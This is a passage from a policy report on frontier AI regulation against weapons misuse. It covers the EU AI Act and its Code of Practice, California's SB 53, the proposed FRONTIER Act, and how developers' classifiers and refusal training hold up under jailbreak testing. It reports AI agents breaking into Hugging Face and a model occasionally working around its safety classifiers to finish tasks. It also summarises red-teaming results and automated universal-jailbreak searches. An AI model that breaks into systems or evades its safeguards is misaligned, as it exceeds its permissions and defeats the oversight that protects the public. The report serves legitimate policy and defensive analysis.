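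This flexibility makes sense because a safeguard that works on a developer's own servers may do nothing for an open-weight model, and a law that required today's techniques could soon oblige companies to maintain obsolete ones. The Code also defines "appropriate" more fully than Resolution 1540, which uses the same word. Under the Code, an appropriate measure must be suitable and necessary for its purpose, and signatories acknowledge that this will often mean at least the state of the art.

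Sudarshan and Righetti (2026) point out in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards are effective, compare them between models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. Without an agreed method, a regulator that thinks a developer's safeguards are too weak will have trouble proving it.

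### What signing the Code changes

Developers covered by Article 55 must comply with it whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. Signing gives them a recognised way to show compliance, and the Commission has promised signatories more trust, but they can still be investigated. As the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Act reserves a legal presumption of compliance for companies that follow a European harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that EU standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A signatory that breaks one of the Code's commitments does not automatically break the law, because the fines are for breaches of the Act.

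*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is the most prominent company that refused to sign any of the Code.

Meta must still meet the obligations even though it rejected the Code. Under *Article 55*, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. According to Christoph, under the Commission's guidelines, such companies should expect more requests for information and should give more detailed answers. The Commission also draws on the Code when it assesses their alternatives, so even companies that rejected it have to consider how their methods compare.

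### Enforcement since August 2026

Four articles of the Act set out the Commission's powers, which it exercises through the AI Office:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model when that information is insufficient or its scientific advisers raise an alert. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
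- Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk and, in the worst case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a developer's own promises legally binding.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum fine would exceed €9 billion. Article 101 sets the same maximum for withholding information or access as for other violations, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these fail.

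The Office soon used its mildest power, the formal request for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent the first requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients. The questions covered copyright as well as safety and security.

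OpenAI and Anthropic received further requests for information about the break-ins their AI agents carried out before the Security Council's September meeting. The EU AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

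In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. But by early December it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission has therefore not yet used the Act's stronger powers, and none of the publicly known inquiries concerns help with a weapon.

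The agent cases have also exposed a weakness that a weapons duty could share. The Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. The Commission's best argument that it does is probably Article 55, which covers risks from a model's *development* as well as its use. A drafter should settle in the text whether the duty applies before release, because an unreleased model may not yet have any safeguards, and a thief or a dishonest employee could misuse it months before any customer sees it.

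The AI Office might not notice. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for these models had 36 people when its powers began. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. Christoph cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent scientists also advises the Office, and SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, announced in February that it would develop biological threat evaluations for the Office as part of a consortium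 that monitors CBRN risks from AI.

But the Office still depends heavily on what developers tell it, as civil society groups and researchers pointed out in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They want the EU to be able to independently check developers' claims about test results and computing power.

### GovAI's report on biological risk

GovAI, a research organisation that belongs to the same consortium as SecureBio, has examined how well the system works for biological weapons. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, argues that the present rules give developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and what they tell the AI Office. It identifies three weaknesses:

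- Developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the Office can't easily compare their results.
- Evaluations mostly concern the standard public version of a model and pay less consistent attention to other versions, such as those for trusted access.
- The Office sees little of how developers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk, before or after release.

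The gap in trusted access matters in cases like the university laboratory. Testing the public version shows whether the classifier stops an anonymous user, but not what a dishonest laboratory member could do with the version that answers in full.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas. It says developers should evaluate trusted access separately, and set up processes for monitoring biological risk after release, escalating concerns and reporting incidents. They should report how well their safeguards perform and withstand attempts to defeat them. They should also link each capability threshold to a named response, and report biological uplift in a standard format.

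The last two would make the biggest difference to a regulator. A developer's framework already has to describe in general terms what protection each tier needs. If it also named the specific response for each tier, the AI Office could check whether the developer had carried it out. And if every developer measured uplift against the same baseline, such as what a novice can do with only a search engine, the Office could see when one company had accepted a danger that another thought worth blocking.

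These proposals are meant to fill gaps in the Code, and GovAI acknowledges that some would need new guidance from the Office or a revised Code. A standard format would also make evidence easier to compare, but it would not make weak evidence stronger.

### What a worldwide duty could copy

European officials would like other countries to adopt similar rules. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in November that the EU was pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested when the Code appeared that the Code's safety chapter might shape global expectations.

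The separation between Article 55 and the Code is the most useful feature to copy. Article 55 is short and contains no technical detail that will soon go out of date, so a drafter could put its obligations into a resolution almost unchanged. Experts could write the technical guidance separately and revise it without another Security Council vote. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The Act's treatment of companies that don't sign the Code would also suit an international text, in which a state could either follow the guidance or show that its own method worked as well.

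A worldwide duty should also copy the EU's rules that every developer must analyse CBRN risk and may not release a model until it has judged that risk acceptable. But it should not let developers alone decide what is acceptable. In the EU, the Commission can challenge a company that sets its limits too high. Under an international duty, the reviewer would be the developer's own government, which might own part of the company or regard it as a national champion. That government could copy the EU's procedure exactly into law and then accept whatever limits the company proposed. To prevent this, the guidance would need common minimum thresholds, which makes GovAI's proposals on thresholds and uplift more important internationally than in Europe.

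The EU's enforcement would be harder to reproduce, because the Commission itself fines the developers of general-purpose models, while a duty modelled on Resolution 1540 would depend on more than 190 governments. The EU leaves its data protection law to national authorities, and Christoph observes that this fragmentation has slowed enforcement. Parts of the AI Act also rely on national authorities, and by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to 高.

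Few states would need a unit like the AI Office, since most have no frontier developers. States with frontier developers could share evaluation methods, as the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea are already trying to do through an international network. Other governments could rely on the evaluation results if developers allowed regulators to pass them on.

Other governments can't share the EU's market power. Foreign developers obey the Act because they want European customers and would lose a great deal of money if they were banned from selling there. A small country that threatened to ban a model might simply lose access to it. For the same reason, the Act can't compel a foreign developer that offers its model only in its home country. Only that developer's own government could make it install safeguards.

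## What California and other American states require, and what Congress is considering

Most of the best-known frontier developers are American, but in early December 2026 no federal law required them to assess a model's risks before releasing it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has filled part of this gap since it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can fine them if they don't. But the law lets each company decide almost entirely what to commit to in its framework.

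### How California defines a catastrophe

The duties in SB 53 depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have done one of these things:

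- provided "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law doesn't define "expert-level". It most naturally means help as good as an expert would give, so a model that matched a virologist at rescuing a failing virus culture would probably qualify. A model that turned a complete beginner into a mediocre technician might not, although that could matter just as much. An international text could avoid the problem by referring to uplift instead.

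The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This is fair to developers, who shouldn't be liable when a model repeats a textbook. But much of a model's help consists of finding and explaining public information, so a company could argue that each fact in a dangerous answer was already in some journal. The state's best reply would be that the model had diagnosed why a particular person's experiment failed, which no journal could have done.

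The casualty threshold also leaves out smaller attacks. A chemical attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured ten would not meet the definition unless it also did enormous damage to property. Resolution 1540 has no minimum number of victims, so copying California's threshold would make the AI duty narrower than the resolution it is modelled on.

### What developers must publish and report

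The law requires large frontier developers, which it defines by computing power and revenue, to have a framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

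A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the redacted information for five years but, unlike signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, they don't have to give the regulator an unredacted framework.

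Developers send confidential reports to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

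SB 53 counts a model's help with a weapon as an incident only once the harm has happened, and it counts theft of a model's parameters or loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk counts even if no one is hurt. A company that learned that thieves had copied a model capable of helping with a biological weapon would have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state until someone was hurt, and by then the warning would be of little use.

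SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who makes one.

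This protection is strong but covers only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who noticed that a classifier had stopped working would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

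The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the EU's, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

### A developer that promises little

The law lists four grounds for penalizing a company: failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement about risk or compliance, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own framework. A company can avoid all four even if its safeguards don't protect people very well.

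Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model troubleshoots virus cultures as well as an experienced virologist. In its framework, the developer promised that when a model reached this level, it would forbid weapons work in its terms of use and consider further measures. It adds the ban to its terms, considers further measures but decides against them, and publishes an accurate summary. Then it releases the model to anyone with an email address. The developer has followed its framework and misled nobody. The attorney general could argue that a framework must by definition contain protocols to "mitigate" catastrophic risk, and that a sentence in the terms of use does not mitigate that risk. But the law sets no standard for how much mitigation is enough, and the developer would have a good chance of winning.

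Suppose a more careful competitor promises to run a classifier on every conversation about pathogens, and one weekend an engineer switches it off to repair a fault. The competitor has broken its own framework and could be fined, even though it had a much better safeguard in place for the rest of the year. Its lawyers may well advise it to promise less next time, which it can legally do by publishing a weaker framework with a justification.

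Supporters of California's law rely on publicity to deter companies from writing weak safety frameworks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into accountability that people can monitor and enforce. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Journalists, customers and legislators can read a weak framework and object to it. Their objections probably restrain a company that sells to hospitals and banks, but will have less effect on one that advertises how few questions its model declines.

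Others find disclosure inadequate for this kind of risk. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises and must depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

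Even so, California's method of enforcement is worth copying. A judge can decide whether a company ran the classifier it promised much more easily than whether its safeguards were "appropriate". But the law sets no minimum for what companies must promise. If it also listed the commitments every framework must include once a model reaches a certain level of danger, the first company would be in breach on the day it published its framework. The competitor would still risk a fine for the weekend when it broke its promise, but it would gain nothing by promising less than the minimum.

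### Bans on unsafe release that did not survive

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo annual third-party audits and be able to shut the models down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The first such harm on its list was mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. The company in the example would have had to defend the release itself rather than point to its framework.

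Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the debate over the bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. His first objection has some force for biology, where few specialised tools have any safeguards. But it is a reason to cover more models, and the law he signed a year later also covers only the largest.

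That law, SB 53, had the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed Anthropic among its supporters, along with labour and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill before it passed. One late change made the risk assessments for internal models confidential.

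In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have forbidden large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite removed the ban. The New York law still goes beyond California's, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect in January 2027.

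Illinois has also enacted a law, S.B. 315. Like the other two, it is built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks in these laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers had already adopted and published such frameworks voluntarily, but their reporting was not consistent or sufficient.

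### The first year of SB 53

Little of the evidence from the first year is public. Incident reports, assessments of internal use and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year, but only from January 2027. Outsiders therefore can't compare what developers have chosen to publish with what they have told the state.

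The best-known test of SB 53 came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, which covers loss of control only if it injures or kills someone. Wiener said that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers report events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. The break-in might not have met that test either, but a foiled attempt to make a weapon with a model's help would have been more likely to count under SB 1047 than under SB 53.

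The most detailed study of the law so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November with Scott Singer as lead writer. It explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify their claims.

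This design relies on both trust and verification, but the verification is much less developed. The law lets the Office of Emergency Services receive and review reports, but it contains no power to inspect a company, test a model or demand the evidence behind a summary. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They say the officials who carry out the law can still decide how detailed a framework must be, a decision that is important for weapons. A company can describe its approach as "we apply appropriate mitigations" or as "we block these categories of request and test the block in this way", but it can be caught breaking only the second commitment.

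Moses is harsher. He writes on the forum LessWrong that companies' risk reports have consistently underestimated threats and left out important facts, such as AI agents that went out of control. He wants the state to make companies accept more independent evaluators.

Moses lists two California laws on AI auditing, neither of which requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for giving auditors government credentials, and the criteria for choosing them are due in May 2027. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court can consider the audit but need not treat it as conclusive. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI to register and meet standards of independence. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend, by 16 November, whether and how to require independent verification, auditors inside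 companies, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting. Several of these ideas were in a bill he vetoed two years earlier.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), builds on California's SB 53. It uses the state law's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word and adds a regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days.

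| | SB 53 (in force) | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | The developer decides, within ten required subjects | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements |
| Outside checks | None required | Yearly audits for large developers; licensed verifiers as well for the very largest |
| Redacted information | The developer keeps it | The developer sends it to the Commerce Department |
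| Theft of a model's parameters | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

Under the bill, an auditor would check whether a company had kept to its framework, while a verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The company with the weak terms of use would pass the audit but should fail the verification. Verifiers would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, and would lose their licences if they lost their independence from the AI industry.

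The consequences of a bad report are less certain. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier in writing what it had done or intended to do, and would have to publish a redacted version of the report. The penalties cover a company that refuses to hire a verifier, withholds access or does not respond, but they do not expressly cover one that responds but does not fix the fault. The department's regulations could require corrective action.

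The standard that verifiers would apply is also poorly suited to weapons. Under it, mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that risk for biology, but a company can produce impressive figures for the benefits of faster drug discovery. A very useful model could therefore pass with a weak safeguard even if a better one were inexpensive. The duty would work better if it required developers to take reasonably available precautions, however useful the model was.

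Emergency orders are the bill's most original feature. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. An order could be limited to certain users, purposes or means of access, and could depend on whether specified safeguards were present. For example, the Secretary could forbid a company to serve unverified customers until its classifier worked. That would impose two of the proposed duty's safeguards, customer verification and a working classifier, without the statute naming either. But this is a power for emergencies, and a state that relied on it alone would be acting after the dangerous model existed.

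Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him as wanting to protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers clear rules. The sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that do not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

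### Stronger proposals in Congress and outside it

The break-in at Hugging Face also led to a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to obey. Such orders would not help with open-weight models, because developers cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

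*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The duty of care would be the biggest departure from SB 53. It is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm to others, so a company could breach it even while keeping every promise it had published. The duty would bring back much of what SB 1047 had required, but the draft would also override state AI laws.

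The newest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, dated 4 December 2026. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, drafted it and named no sponsor in Congress, so it is further from becoming law than the others. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys covered systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The institute argues that AI could help people build chemical and biological weapons, and that no federal law requires developers to evaluate such risks before release. Because the testing must come before any use, the requirement would also cover models that a company runs only internally. AEI's objection to prescriptive rules applies fully here, because a statute that bans a class of systems has to define that class, and the definition may become outdated.

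### Whether Washington will override the states

A federal law could replace the state laws with stronger rules, or remove them and put little in their place. In December 2025, the White House issued an executive order against state AI laws, and a Justice Department task force now targets state laws including California's. The Future of Life Institute considers the order fairly weak without action by Congress, and the White House has since asked Congress to override state laws by statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's AI laws, and it has contested every such attempt since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

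Members of Congress have tried to trade an override of state AI laws for federal rules. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of a broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have suspended state AI regulation for three years and established the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in statute, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). One safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The sponsors then drew a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, from that draft, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

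The override in the FRONTIER Act has no end date, but it is limited to three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. In those areas, states could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. SB 53 covers the same areas, though California could argue that obligations already in force are not new. A state law that required developers to block weapons requests or verify certain customers does not clearly fall into any of the three, so the bill's wording might leave states free to require safeguards, which no state has yet done. Developers would certainly challenge such a law, and a court might find that it conflicted with the federal scheme as a whole.

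The same problem would arise internationally. The federal government would be responsible for any duty that the Security Council or a treaty placed on the United States, including for what California did or failed to do. If Congress overrode the state laws and the federal replacement then stalled or proved weak, the United States, which has the most frontier developers, would have fewer binding rules than it has now. A drafter can guard against this by expressly allowing stricter national and regional laws, so that no government can cite the international minimum as a reason to repeal them.

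## Writing the duty to refuse and block weapons requests

Neither the EU nor any American state expressly requires developers to make their models refuse weapons requests. A worldwide duty to do so would have to define success, which is difficult because no safeguard is perfect. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that his team at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, has got past the safeguards of every model it has tried, though one took ten minutes and another more than seven hours. Because safeguards vary this much, the most useful wording would require developers to show that theirs withstand a stated level of attack.

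### How developers protect a hosted model

Unlike a model that people download, a hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The developer can therefore add safeguards at several points, from choosing training data to closing accounts.

The earliest safeguard is to filter the training data. A developer can remove documents about, say, growing dangerous pathogens before the model learns from them. Users can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't have, however they phrase a request, so filtering still helps when every later layer fails. But papers that would help a weapon-maker also help people who design vaccines, and a filtered model can still reason from general biology or from documents that a user gives it. Developers disclose little about this layer. The description of training data in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos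 5.1 models lists "deduplication and classification" among the filtering methods and does not mention weapons.

The next safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer gives the model many examples of dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. This stops people who openly ask for help with a weapon, and adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. It works less well when a dangerous question looks like ordinary research, or when a user has found a misleading way to ask it. Engineers call these misleading methods jailbreaks, and a universal jailbreak works on most dangerous questions in a subject. A model also can't check what users tell it about themselves. According to its system card, Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Anthropic's Opus 5.

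Classifiers don't rely on the main model's judgement, so a user who talks the model out of a refusal still has to get past them. The first classifiers checked the user's question and the model's answer separately. Newer ones read the two together, because each can look innocent alone, and can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI uses two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the answer breaks the rules. However, classifiers miss content that differs too much from their training examples, and they struggle with questions that a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker would ask in the same words. Anthropic also found that the model Mythos 5.1 very occasionally worked around safety classifiers to finish a user's task.

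When a classifier detects a forbidden subject, the developer can block the answer or have a weaker model write it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 routes such questions to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of biology. A user whose question is flagged by mistake then still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one, so the developer can use a more sensitive classifier. But the second model may be easier to jailbreak. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful jailbreak ran on the fallback model. That limits the damage to what the weaker model can do, but a regulator who tested only the stronger model would miss these jailbreaks.

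A user could spread a project over many harmless-looking conversations. To catch this, developers store conversations and search them for patterns. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this is why Fable users have to accept 30 days of data retention. Much of this monitoring happens after the model has answered, but it does find people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven subjects. WDBO reports that in one case someone asked for help making a virus more harmful. Outsiders cannot tell how many such users the company missed.

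The last layer is the account ban. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for violations of every kind. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals, compared with 3% in its figures for the previous six months. Strict enforcement therefore bans some users wrongly. A ban also achieves little if the user can open another account, and preventing that requires identity checks.

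### How well the safeguards hold

The most detailed public evidence concerns Anthropic's classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's first paper on them, reported that the classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also led to 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared an older safeguard design with three newer ones. The researchers offered testers rewards for finding a single strategy that made a protected model answer eight questions about CBRN weapons in detail. An automated grader compared the answers with those of an unprotected model. The researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk flaw if it worked on more than five of the eight questions and produced at least half as much detail as the unprotected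 model.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe inside the main model, then a classifier for suspicious exchanges | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

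The probe in the last design is a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity as it writes. It adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity, and it sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system. The one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find, and no strategy got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

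The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in strength over the other new designs is much less certain. If the last system were as weak as the third, testers would have found 1.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence that it is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, also changed the questions and the reward scheme between rounds. They acknowledge that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

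Getting past the safeguards can also make a model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it took a difficult science test. Its score fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. A weapon-maker who used the first attack would have got wrong answers to about two-thirds of such questions. But the gap between the two scores suggests that an attacker who kept looking might find a method that weakens the model less.

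The AI Security Institute's evidence is more independent and covers several companies, though it names few of them. The seven-hour model came out six months after the ten-minute one, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the difference in expert effort at 40-fold. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. The latest models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it depends on who is attacking. According to Davies, more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, and most of the improvement came from companies that invested in classifiers and extra training. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as attributing differences in strength to "how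 much company effort and resource" went into the defences. This explanation matters more to a drafter than the times do, because it means companies can improve weak safeguards if a law gives them a reason to.

Attackers have improved too. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers now also automate this search, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. But according to the security company Penligent, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before that model's release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about. The biology safeguards may well be stronger, as they were on the model Davies describes, but these results are a reason not to rely on a developer's own search alone.

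Even a strong classifier cannot block weapons requests in conversations it does not run on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No jailbreak test would have revealed this gap, because the classifiers worked. A regulator would have had to ask which conversations they covered.

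### Repeated attempts

A safeguard that blocks 99.5% of attempts sounds almost perfect, but a determined person will try more than once. Suppose that each attempt is independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that the safeguard blocks all of *n* attempts is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

With 200 attempts, this chance is about 63%. If the developer bans the user after five attempts, it falls to about 2.5%. On these assumptions, the ban lowers the chance far more than a modest improvement in the classifier would. But someone who can open 40 accounts gets 200 attempts again, which brings the chance back to 63%.

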